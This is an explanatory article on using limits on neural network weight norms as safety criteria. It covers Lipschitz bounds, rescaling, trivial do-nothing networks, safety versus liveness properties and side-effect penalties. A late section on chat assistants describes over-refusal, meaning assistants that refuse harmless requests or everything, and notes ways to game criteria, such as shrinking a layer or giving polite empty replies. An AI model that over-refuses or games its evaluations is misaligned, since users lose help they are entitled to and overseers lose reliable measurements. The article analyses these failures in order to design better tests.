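# Limits on the size of neural network weights as safety criteria, and what they cost in usefulness

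## What a limit on weights says about a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A norm constraint limits how large the weights may be, or how far they may move from those of a reference model, which somebody has already checked. Such limits are ordinary tools in machine learning. Roch's university lecture slides, *Regularization*, list constraints on parameter values among the usual ways to reduce a network's error on data not used in training.

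Limits on weights are appealing as safety criteria because anyone who has the file of weights can measure them. For some norms, a small value also proves that a small change in the network's input cannot cause a large change in its output. A safety criterion, a condition that a system must meet before anyone accepts it as safe, could then be a single inequality. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to want networks with low sensitivity, including better behaviour on new or disturbed inputs and stability when a learned model of a physical system runs repeatedly on its own output. However, a network can satisfy the inequality while doing nothing, or while doing something dangerous. A network that does its job well can also fail the inequality for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

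### Layers and norms

The simplest networks work in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds another list of numbers, the biases, and applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. A common choice for that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Each entry of a layer's result is the output of one neuron, and the neurons between the network's input and its final output are its hidden neurons. With one hidden layer, the whole computation is

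f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ the biases.

Several norms measure the size of a weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm, written ‖W‖ here, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A cruder measure is the largest absolute value of any entry, and limiting it limits the magnitude of every weight. When there is a reference model, any of these norms can be applied to the difference between the current weights and the reference weights.

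The measures can give very different results. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and a 100-by-100 matrix with 0.1 in every position both have a Frobenius norm of 10. But the identity has a spectral norm of 1 and the second matrix has a spectral norm of 10, because its small entries add up when it multiplies a vector whose entries are all equal. A cap of 0.5 on each entry would reject the identity but allow the second matrix, even though it can stretch a vector tenfold.

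### From the layers to the whole network

Safety depends on the behaviour of the function f, and the usual link between weights and behaviour is the Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes it as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small disturbances of the input. The worst case covers every possible pair of inputs, including pairs the network will never receive.

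For a network with one hidden layer, an upper bound on K takes a few lines. Choose two inputs, x and y. After the first matrix and its bias, the two results differ by (W₁x + b₁) − (W₁y + b₁). The bias cancels and leaves W₁(x − y), whose length is at most ‖W₁‖ times the length of x − y. ReLU cannot increase this difference, since two numbers never end up further apart after negative values have become zero. The second matrix stretches what remains by a factor of at most ‖W₂‖, and its bias cancels in the same way. Altogether

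‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − y‖

so the Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖. More layers add more factors. This is the product bound: one multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If the product is 1.41, a sensor error of size 0.1 can move the output by 0.141 at most, whatever the sensor was reading.

People use the bound because, as Kuang and colleagues note, no efficient algorithm computes the exact constant for an arbitrary network. The product takes little computation and is always a valid upper bound, but it may be far from the true constant. W₂ may shrink the direction that W₁ stretches most, and ReLU may block the signal altogether. Kuang and colleagues give an example with one number per layer: y = ReLU(1000x), then z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is 1,000,000, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0, because y is never negative and z is therefore always zero.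 They also cite earlier measurements on larger networks, where the gap ranged from a factor of 100 to a factor above 10²⁰.

A cap on each entry also gives a bound, though a weaker one. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) contains the calculation. If no entry exceeds c in absolute value, a matrix with I rows and J columns has a spectral norm of at most √(I × J) · c. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, the product of the three layer bounds is 280,000 · c³, which is 280 when c = 0.1 and 0.28 when c = 0.01. The guarantee depends as much on the shape of the network as on the cap, so a cap that is strict for a narrow network may be useless for a wide one.

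The best-known use of a cap on weights is in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which trains a generator of artificial data against another network, the critic. The method requires the critic's Lipschitz constant to be limited, so it clips every critic weight to between −c and c. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that clipping limits the constant to a value that depends on c and the critic's architecture. But *Wasserstein GAN* calls clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. If c is large, the weights can take a long time to reach their limit, which makes it harder to train the critic fully. If c is small and the critic has many layers, the gradients used to update the early layers can shrink almost to zero. The paper still used clipping because it was simple and already performed well.

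### The same function with different norms

All of this runs in one direction, from small weights to low sensitivity. The reverse inference fails, and a very small network is enough to see it. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

Each hidden neuron takes one input with weight 1, and the output adds the two neurons with weight 1 each. The spectral norm is 1 for the first layer and √2 for the second, so the product bound is about 1.41. The bound is exact here because, when both inputs are positive and increase by the same amount, the output changes by √2 times the change in the input.

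If we divide the first hidden neuron's input weight by 100 and multiply its output weight by 100, the neuron contributes 100 · ReLU(x₁/100), which equals ReLU(x₁) for every x₁. No test of its outputs could tell the new network from the old one, even though their weight norms are very different.

| | Original weights | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 1 | 100 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights together | 2 | 100.01 |
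| Product bound | 1.41 | 100.005 |
| Distance from the original weights (Frobenius) | 0 | 99.005 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A ReLU network's weights can be rescaled without changing the function it computes, because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) for every positive α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the rule with biases included: a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by α, and its outgoing weights are divided by α. Each hidden neuron can have a different α, so a network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand scale factors that can be changed independently without affecting its behaviour.

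Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network with generic weights has a mathematically equivalent network whose product bound is as large as one likes. Their proof rescales a single hidden neuron by a factor that grows without limit. This fails if the hidden layer has only one neuron, because the factor cancels in the product and leaves the bound unchanged, or if all the weights are zero, because there is nothing to rescale. Neither exception matters much for networks of practical interest.

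Suppose a safety criterion requires the product bound to be below 10. The original network above passes and its rescaled version fails, although both compute the same function. The criterion can therefore reject a good network, but it cannot accept one that is more sensitive than it allows, because the product is an upper bound on sensitivity however the weights are written.

A developer can also tighten the bound before it is measured by searching for the rescaling with the smallest product. Kuang and colleagues did this for a three-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The product bound fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, without changing what the network computes. A more elaborate method, ECLipsE, which also uses the fact that ReLU never decreases, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone achieved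 a little over half of that reduction.

The product bound does not depend on the biases. Another construction by Kuang and colleagues has one input, one output and, say, 100 hidden neurons, with input weights of 1 and output weights that alternate between −1 and +1. Its product bound is 100. If all the biases equal 1, the neurons cancel in pairs, so the output is constant and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with a negative output weight are active for inputs between −1 and 1, and the output has a slope of −50 there. The two networks have identical weight matrices, so every norm of those matrices is also the same.

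The distance between a network's weights and those of a reference model is a poor measure of how much their outputs differ. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) quote a known bound for fully connected networks with L layers of at most N neurons, inputs no larger than m and weight matrices with norm at most R. The output at a given input changes by at most (N·m + 1) · N · L² · R^(L−1) times the largest change in any single weight. With two layers, 100 neurons, m = 1 and R = 2, that factor is 80,800, so if every weight changes by 0.001, the bound guarantees only that the output moves by no more than about 81. They also prove that rescaling can make the distance between two networks' weights arbitrarily large while the difference in their outputs stays the same.

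That false alarm is harmless, but the factor R^(L−1) points to a worse error, in which a small change in the weights can greatly change the output. In the rescaled network above, raising the first input weight from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the weights by a distance of only 0.01 but doubles the first neuron's contribution, from ReLU(x₁) to 2 · ReLU(x₁). The same step in the original network, from 1 to 1.01, changes that contribution by one per cent. A limit on distance therefore proves little without a limit on the reference model's own weights.

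Gonon and colleagues propose a measure that avoids the problem. For each path from an input to an output, they multiply the weights along the path. The distance between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between these products. In the rescaled example, the first path's product is still 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the distance to the original is zero. If no weight changes sign, the output changes by at most this distance times the larger of 1 and the largest input entry. The theorem covers many modern image networks but not attention, the central mechanism of today's language models.

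The theorem on rescaling has a partial converse, which says that a function that is not very sensitive can be written with small weights. Jentzen and Kröger (2022) show this in *On bounds for norms of reparameterized ReLU artificial neural network parameters* for networks with one hidden layer, a single output and inputs from a bounded box. Among all the weight settings that give the same function on the box, at least one has a norm of no more than a constant times (S^½ + S), where S is the function's Lipschitz constant plus the absolute value of the function at some fixed input. The square root appears because a neuron with slope K can split it into √K in its incoming weights and √K in its outgoing weight.

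A more explicit version of the result gives a figure for the example. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the same function can be computed with no weight or bias above 16. The original weights, all equal to 1, are well within that bound, while the rescaled weights, which include a 100, far exceed it. The bound depends on the function's value as well as its Lipschitz constant. These shallow networks can therefore avoid large weights whenever both are small, though a developer still has to find suitable weights. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

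### Networks that pass without doing the task

A network whose weights and biases are all zero passes zeros from layer to layer and outputs zero for every input. Its Frobenius norm, spectral norms, largest entry and product bound are all 0, so it meets every upper limit on norms by the widest possible margin. It is a trivial system, meaning one that satisfies the criterion without doing the task. A limit on distance from a reference model is harder for this network to meet, because its distance equals the norm of the reference model. The trivial system under that limit is the unchanged reference model, which has learned nothing new.

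A network whose weights are all zero can be dangerous, even though it is perfect by the measure that the norm constraint protects. Suppose a network drives a car by scoring "brake", "hold speed" and "accelerate", and the car takes the action with the highest score. If every weight is zero and the output biases are 0, 0 and 1 respectively, the car accelerates whether the motorway is empty or a pedestrian is in front of the bumper. The weight matrices have norm zero, and the network's exact Lipschitz constant, not just an upper bound on it, is also zero, so no disturbance of the camera image can change its output.

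Roch notes that it is common to leave biases out of the penalty on large parameters, since a bias only shifts the position of a function and penalising it often makes the network fit its data too poorly. Including biases in the limit would not help much here anyway. The car acts on the highest score, so a bias of 0.001 on "accelerate" does the same harm as a bias of 1. A cap on biases helps somewhat more if the network's output is itself a quantity, such as the throttle opening, because it then limits how large the constant network's output can be. But zero is not a safe value for every quantity, since a steering angle of zero, for example, is wrong in every bend.

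A more sophisticated norm would not let a limit on weights distinguish safe networks from dangerous ones. Jentzen and Kröger prove the case of a Lipschitz constant of zero by setting all the weights to zero and the output bias to the function's value. Every constant function can be represented this way, whether its value is the right answer or a fatal one, so a norm can measure only the size of that value.

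A norm constraint limits how much a network's output varies, but it does not ensure that the output is right. If the network is known to give the correct answer at one input with some margin, a small Lipschitz constant guarantees the same answer at nearby inputs. This does not help the network that always accelerates at inputs where it should brake, because its answer there is already wrong. Evidence of correctness has to come from elsewhere, such as a minimum level of task performance written into the criterion.

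Anyone who proposes a limit on weights as a safety criterion should explain what can be proved from the limit, how much it reduces performance on the task, and what rules out a trivial system that meets the limit without doing the task. This applies to limits for image classifiers, language models, controllers and updates to existing models.

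## How to write a criterion that a system doing nothing fails

A rock would be the best possible agent if only safety mattered. Arbital's *Safe but useless*, an article on an AI alignment website, recommends the rock as the ideal mathematical model of an agent with maximal safety and minimal usefulness. The article also gives the example of safety scissors that are just sharp enough to cut paper, which can still injure somebody who tries hard enough. Covering the blades with foam rubber removes the danger, but the scissors no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that helps only if somebody can name a good use for cut clay.

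Arbital gives the example of a very powerful AI system that may output only a single bit, a "yes" when a proof checker has confirmed that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The system could withhold a proof, but people could trust a "yes". But nobody knows how to achieve much with such answers. A criterion should therefore name the task in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose system fails at one task can point to another at which it succeeds.

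A broader argument against aiming only for safety is that anyone can already build an AI system that will not destroy the world, because any weak system meets that standard. It is harder to build one that is both safe and capable of the work people need. Researchers who aim only for safety may solve the easy problem and believe they have solved the hard one. A criterion for accepting systems is therefore of little use if a system that has never been switched on passes it, although people may still have good reasons to leave a system switched off.

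The rock is safe only where inaction is harmless. The all-zero network that always accelerates is more like a rock on the accelerator pedal.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met the same problem when they began to prove programs correct. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "the program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and a program that never stops satisfies it. "The program eventually stops" is a liveness property, and it needs its own proof by a different technique.

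Lamport's first example has two processes, a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. The buffer has room for b messages, so the number of messages in it, n, must satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Suppose the computer only runs the producer. It fills the buffer and then waits forever for room, so no message reaches the consumer, but n stays within its permitted range. Lamport allows such runs in the safety proof, because they cannot break the property, and notes that a liveness proof has to exclude them. Lamport later described safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do. The RWTH Aachen lecture *Safety and Liveness Properties* gives the reason for wanting both: "Doing nothing easily fulfills a safety property".

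Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give exact definitions. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that have it. P is a safety property if every violation has a point of no return:

for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ lies in P

P is a liveness property if there is never such a point:

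for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ lies in P

They also prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. The other part contains every run except those in the safety part but not in P, so only the runs in P belong to both. Most of the proof shows that this second part is a liveness property.

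Traffic lights at a crossing of two roads illustrate the definitions. The safety requirement is that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. The liveness requirement is that each road gets a green light infinitely often. The last column of the table adds a deadline.

| Programme for the lights | Never both green | Each road green again and again | At least 10 seconds of green for each road in every 90 seconds |
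|---|---|---|---|
| All red forever | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Both green forever | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Each road green for 0.1 seconds a minute, in turn | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Each road green for 30 seconds in turn, with 5 seconds of red between | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Lights that stay red forever pass the first test and fail the second. But an observer could never prove that they fail the second, because even after an hour of red, a light might still turn green. The liveness requirement is also so weak that a green light lasting a tenth of a second would satisfy it, though no car could cross in that time.

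The deadline solves both problems. It is also a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a 90-second stretch with too little green is a violation that nothing later can undo. They also count the absence of deadlock, a state in which a program is stuck, as a safety property. So the lecture's slogan is slightly too broad, since some formal safety properties do require action. An idle system should fail the criterion, whichever formal class the criterion belongs to.

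Liveness means that something good eventually happens, but "eventually" doesn't apply to a network that turns one input into one output. The counterpart for such a network is that it does its task, which a tester can check on a finite set of examples.

### Rules that pass because they never apply

A system that does nothing can pass even a rule that demands action. Suppose the rule is that an acknowledgement must follow every request. A model checker, which is a program that examines every possible behaviour of a design against such a rule, will report success if the design never makes a request. This is called a vacuous pass, because the rule has the form "if A, then later B" and A never happens. At the crossing, a controller that keeps every light red forever satisfies "if a car is waiting, its light later turns green" when the sensor is broken and never registers a car.

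Engineers can detect this by replacing B with something impossible and running the checker again. If the altered rule still passes, there were no requests, so the first result did not depend on the acknowledgement. They can also prove that the design allows requests.

A vacuous pass is not always a fault. For instance, a rule about a feature that one version of a chip leaves out should pass vacuously on that version. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, points out that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a great deal of computation, while studies report that engineers do not consider all the detected cases to be problems.

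If a network that drives a car never accelerates, it satisfies the rule "never accelerate towards a pedestrian" vacuously, and a tester can discover this by counting the scenes in which it accelerates. The same check does not help with a limit on the Lipschitz constant, because that limit applies to every pair of inputs and the all-zero network satisfies it non-vacuously.

### The least restrictive controller

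Control engineers make a stronger demand, that a controller should restrict the machine no more than safety requires. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a machine by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown". A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, but not others, such as a breakdown.

Let L be the set of sequences that the machine can produce on its own, K a set of sequences that the designer wants to allow, K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, and Σᵤ the events that nobody can disable. K is controllable if

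K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, if the machine has stayed within K̄ so far, an uncontrollable event cannot take it outside K̄. The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, because an uncontrollable event after a sequence from either set leads to another sequence that the same set allows. Every specification therefore contains a single largest controllable set, which Ramadge and Wonham call "minimally restrictive".

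Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each animal has its own doors. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals out of each other's rooms and always leave them a way back to their starting rooms. Closing every door it can would meet both requirements, since the cat would stay in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. Ramadge and Wonham rule this out by also requiring the greatest possible freedom of movement. Their supervisor gives both animals an open door at the start. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4.

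The largest controllable set may be empty. If it is, no supervisor can meet the requirements, and someone has to change the machine or the specification. This model also has a single best answer, but Ramadge and Wonham note that some extensions do not, such as those with communication delays.

### Four repairs

Let N(w) be the norm of a network's weights w, c the cap on that norm, and P(w) the network's performance on its task. Since the all-zero network satisfies N(w) ≤ c for every cap, the simplest repair is to add a performance floor, p:

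N(w) ≤ c and P(w) ≥ p

This works only if p is higher than the score of the best trivial system. If "hold speed" is the right action in 96 of every 100 motorway scenes, a network that always holds speed scores 96%. It would pass a floor of 95% even though it never brakes. It would fail if there were separate floors for scenes that call for braking, holding speed and accelerating. But a network that meets a floor of 99% on braking scenes may still fail to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred.

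Accuracy has another weakness as a floor when a classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a developer multiplies the weights and biases of the last layer by 0.001. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the classes and the accuracy stay the same, but the product bound falls to a thousandth of its old value. A small enough factor can bring any accurate classifier under any positive cap on the product bound. To prevent this, P(w) should count an answer as correct only if its margin, the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest other score, reaches a stated size.

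Another repair makes the task compulsory and then looks for the smallest norm:

minimise N(w) subject to P(w) ≥ p

The all-zero network is no longer a candidate, provided that the floor includes a margin. But the chosen network may still be too sensitive. Suppose that a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, must output at least 1 for the input a and at most −1 for the input −a. The smallest weight that does this is 1/a, which is 1 when a = 1 but 100 when a = 0.01. This gives the least sensitive network of this form that does the task, but it may still be far too sensitive, because the formula doesn't cap the norm. Minimising the norm also gives up any performance above the floor that would need a larger norm. A developer can instead maximise P(w) subject to N(w) ≤ c. This adds a cap but drops the floor, so even the best network under the cap may perform badly.

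A single score can require both properties in each test case:

score = number of cases handled correctly and safely ÷ number of all cases

Certified accuracy, the usual measure for image classifiers, counts a case only if the network's answer is both correct and certified as stable, so good behaviour in one case cannot make up for a missing property in another. Shrinking the last layer inflates this score less if the safety test compares the margin with the network's sensitivity, because both fall by the same factor. But the network that always holds speed still scores 96%, because it is perfectly stable and is right in 96 of 100 scenes. The pass mark has to be above 96%, or the test set has to contain more scenes that call for braking.

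The last repair applies the idea from the maze:

C* = the largest set C such that every member of C is safe

The members can be sequences of events or, for a network, settings of its weights. Requiring the largest safe set tests the restriction rather than any one system, and a rule that permits only the all-zero network fails as soon as a larger safe set exists. However, C* includes doing nothing whenever that is safe. In Ramadge and Wonham's example, the cat may stay in room 2 for ever. A criterion of this kind therefore also needs a minimum performance level for the system that finally runs. "Largest" also depends on what one counts, since rescaled copies of the same ReLU network enlarge a set of weights without adding new behaviour. If the set must be a box in weight space, there may be no single best one, because the union of two boxes is usually not a box and there may be several that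 cannot be safely enlarged.

### A limit on one side of a classifier's output

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, train networks to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A negative output means the inner sphere and a positive output means the outer one. The safety property is

f(x) ≤ 0 for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1

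which guarantees that the network never mistakes an inner point for an outer one. A network that outputs −1 for every input satisfies this too. Half the points come from each sphere, so its accuracy is 50%.

The training method uses the reversed problem described above, which limits the output instead of the norm. It minimises classification error subject to the safety property. To prove the property over the whole ball, the method describes each ReLU by quadratic conditions and relaxes them into a problem solvable in polynomial time. The solution is an upper limit on f, which may be higher than the true maximum.

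For inputs with 5 to 40 dimensions, the best networks satisfied the safety property and had accuracies between 91.4% and 96.9%, so they were not trivial. Their accuracy came from training, since the property would also have accepted the constant network. The property allows no errors on the inner sphere, so the overall accuracy of 91.8% in 40 dimensions corresponds to about 84% on the outer sphere.

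In a second experiment, which replaced the spheres with the surfaces of two boxes, accuracy was 98.6% in two dimensions, 88.1% in three, 82.5% in four and 61.7% in five. By the same arithmetic, the five-dimensional network recognised only about 23% of the outer points. All four networks count as safe, but a floor of 90% would have accepted only the two-dimensional one. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the proved limit is too imprecise here to guide the training.

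Soletskyi and Dalrymple explain why their method cannot provide a similar guarantee for the outer sphere. A bound of this kind on a region also applies to everything between its points, so a guarantee of non-negative outputs on the outer sphere would extend to the inner one. Together with the original property, this would force the network to output zero everywhere, so two reasonable safety limits would leave only a trivial system. Evidence about the outer class therefore has to come from testing.

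They also report that when ordinary training does produce a classifier that is both perfect and safe, its weight matrices have such large norms that verifiers based on approximations cannot prove it is safe. A strict cap on weights would therefore reject a classifier that is safe and does the task.

### Penalties for side effects

An agent that acts in the world can cause damage that its task description does not mention, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box. Designers may respond by subtracting a penalty for such side effects from the agent's reward. Matoba (2024), in *Safe Deep Neural Networks*, divides the design of these penalties into three choices: the baseline for comparison, the measure of deviation from it, and the scale of the penalty. With R(a) for the reward of a plan, d(a) for its deviation from the baseline and λ for the scale, the agent chooses the plan with the highest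 value of

R(a) − λ · d(a)

Suppose a robot can carry a box straight across a room, which earns 10 but breaks a vase, or go round the vase, which takes longer and earns 9. The baseline is the room as it would have been without the robot. Going straight has a deviation of 5 from this baseline, because it moves the box and breaks the vase. Going round has a deviation of 2, because it only moves the box. Standing still earns 0 and has a deviation of 0. If λ is the penalty per unit of deviation, the three plans are worth 10 − 5λ, 9 − 2λ and 0.

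If λ is below 1/3, the robot breaks the vase. If it is above 4.5, the robot stands still, because the penalty for even the careful route exceeds the reward. Only values in between produce the intended behaviour, and a designer cannot calculate that range without knowing the rewards and deviations of the available plans. Raising λ as a precaution can therefore produce a robot that does nothing.

The choice of baseline can reverse which action the penalty favours. Suppose a candle is about to set the curtains on fire. If the penalty compares the room with how it would have been without the robot, saving the curtains counts as a side effect and standing still has no penalty. If it compares the room with how it was at the start, the fire counts against a robot that stands still, so a large λ favours putting out the candle. But this second baseline also counts changes that people make, so the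 robot could reduce its penalty by stopping somebody from moving the furniture.

If the deviation measure ignores the position of the box, the careful route has a deviation of 0 and is worth 9 at every scale, so standing still never scores best. To choose such a measure, the designer has to know in advance which changes the task requires.

A performance floor removes the need to choose λ. Among plans that earn at least 9, the robot should take the one with the smallest deviation, which is the route round the vase. But if the designer raises the floor to 9.5, the only remaining plan breaks the vase.

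### Assistants that refuse

A chat assistant that does nothing but refuse requests gets a perfect score on a safety test made up only of harmful requests. It satisfies the rule "no answer contains dangerous instructions" because it never gives an answer. Even a network whose weights are all zero can do this if its output biases favour the word "no".

The test therefore also needs harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. How the results are combined matters a great deal.

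Suppose one assistant refuses everything, while another refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. On a test with 960 harmful and 40 harmless requests, the first makes the right choice 960 times and the second 948 times. On a test with 500 of each, the first is right 500 times and the second 925 times. Which assistant scores higher depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests, just as the score of the network that always holds speed depends on how many scenes call for braking.

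Multiplying the share of harmful requests refused by the share of harmless requests answered ensures that a system doing nothing fails. An assistant that refuses everything scores 100% × 0% = 0, and one that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 85.5%. An assistant that answers everything also scores 0. But if the test counts every reply that is not a refusal as an answer, an assistant can pass with polite replies that contain no useful information, so the test has to measure whether answers to harmless requests are correct and complete.

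Averages can hide gaps here too. A 10% refusal rate is a nuisance if the refusals are spread over all subjects, but if they include every question about drug doses, a nurse can't use the assistant to check a dose. A separate minimum score for medical questions would reveal this. Refusing can also do direct harm, such as when someone asks what to do after a child has swallowed bleach.

### Performance in an early set of criteria

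In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly made an early attempt to list the conditions a network must meet before people use it where failures are dangerous. Their top goal is that the network is "acceptably safe to perform a specified function", so the criterion includes the task. Its four subgoals are that the network computes the intended function, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs, and produces no hazardous outputs.

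Only the goal about the intended function requires the network to do its task, and a note on that goal allows the network to satisfy the target function partially. Kurd and Kelly consider this more realistic because analysis may be unable to show that a network covers the whole function. They accept partial coverage only if people can identify and mitigate all the hazards in the covered part, but they set no minimum size for that part.

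Because of this gap, a network that always brakes could meet every goal even though the car never moves. Its output is predictable, and no faulty input can change it. Braking is not hazardous on a closed test track with no traffic behind the car. If the developer declares that the network covers only the scenes in which braking is correct, the network also meets the remaining goal.

Kurd and Kelly treat performance as something to trade against safety. They want acceptable performance and warn that restrictions which make a safety argument possible, such as a ban on learning after deployment, could limit the network too much. But their four goals include no minimum level of performance. Requiring a minimum share of the target function, with a separate minimum for each kind of scene, would exclude the car that never moves.

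## Weight size as a guarantee about error on unseen data

A network can fit its training examples by memorising them and still do badly on new ones. Its generalization gap is the difference between its error rates on new data and on training data. Early theory bounded this gap using the number of weights. Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, proved a guarantee that requires more training examples for networks with more weights. However, networks often performed well with far fewer examples than weights, which the theory could not explain.

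### Bartlett's bound

An alternative is to count the size of the weights instead of their number. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, considers networks with two layers of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs follow an S-shaped curve between fixed limits. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most A, the network has d inputs and training uses m examples, then

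error on new data ≤ error estimate from the training set + A³ · √(log d / m)

apart from factors that grow with the logarithms of A and m. The number of hidden neurons doesn't appear, so a huge network with small weights can have a better guarantee than a small network with large ones.

Because A is cubed, the last term grows quickly with A. With 100 inputs and a million examples, and without the omitted factors, the term is about 0.017 for A = 2 but 2.1 for A = 10. A bound of 210% on an error rate is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful. Doubling A requires 64 times as many examples to keep the term the same. For a network with ℓ layers, the exponent of A is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2, which is 15 for five layers.

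The error estimate is stricter than the ordinary training error. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett labels the two classes −1 and +1 and takes the sign of the network's output as its answer. The estimate counts an example as an error if the sign is wrong or if the output lies within a threshold γ of zero. Small weights limit how many different labellings of the same inputs a network can produce with outputs beyond that threshold. If it could produce every labelling, a good fit to the training labels would be no evidence that it will classify unseen data correctly.

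Ordinary training helps keep this estimate low because it pushes outputs towards −1 and +1. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have the wrong sign or an output within 0.5 of zero, since each of these has a squared error of at least 0.25. Bartlett concludes that the theory supports two common practices, penalising large weights and stopping training early.

### The spectral version

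Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended the idea to deep networks with many classes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every network of the given shape satisfies

error on new data ≤ E(γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln h / (γ · m) + √(ln(1/δ) / m) )

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and

R = (ρ₁‖W₁‖ · … · ρ_L‖W_L‖) · ( Σᵢ (Dᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

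| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E(γ) | Share of training examples whose margin is at most γ |
| ‖X‖ | Square root of the summed squared lengths of the m training inputs, so B√m if every input has length B |
| γ | The margin that an example needs in order not to count as an error |
| h | The largest number of inputs or neurons in any layer |
| ρᵢ‖Wᵢ‖ | Lipschitz constant of layer i's activation function times the spectral norm of its weights |
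| Dᵢ | Distance of each neuron's incoming weights from chosen reference values, added up over the layer |

The first bracket in R is the product bound. The second corrects for how the weight is spread over the neurons, and it can be large even when the product bound is small. For example, three layers that each return 100 numbers unchanged have a product bound of 1. With zero as the reference, each Dᵢ is 100 and R is about 520. For 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a generous margin of 1, the first term inside Õ is about 10.7, or 1,070%, if the hidden factors equal 1. With the identity matrix as the reference, every Dᵢ is zero, so the first term is zero too. Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity reference for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

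A developer cannot lower R/γ by shrinking the last layer, because the margins and R shrink by the same factor when the reference is zero. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) likewise points out that a bound using the margin without the norms would be invalid, because anyone could enlarge all the margins by multiplying the weights. However, rescaling single hidden neurons still changes R without changing the function.

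### The gap and the error itself

A criterion based on these theorems could limit either the generalization gap or the error on new data. A network whose weights are all zero meets any limit on the gap. It gives every class a score of zero, and *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) counts a tie between the correct class and another class as an error. The network is therefore wrong on all training data and all new data, so its gap is zero.

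The same network fails a limit on error because its margins are all zero, which makes E(γ) 100% for every positive γ, however small the norms are. The first term of the bound thus serves as a performance floor with a margin. This only works if the limit is strict enough, because a limit of 5% would accept the motorway network that always holds speed.

### Evidence against the norm as a measure

Bartlett and colleagues had some evidence that their measure rises with the difficulty of the learning task. They trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms was closely related to the gap, while the ordinary norm of the weights was not. During training the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin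 removed the growth. These tests mainly varied the data, so they are weaker evidence on whether the measure can rank different networks trained on the same data, which a criterion for accepting networks would have to do.

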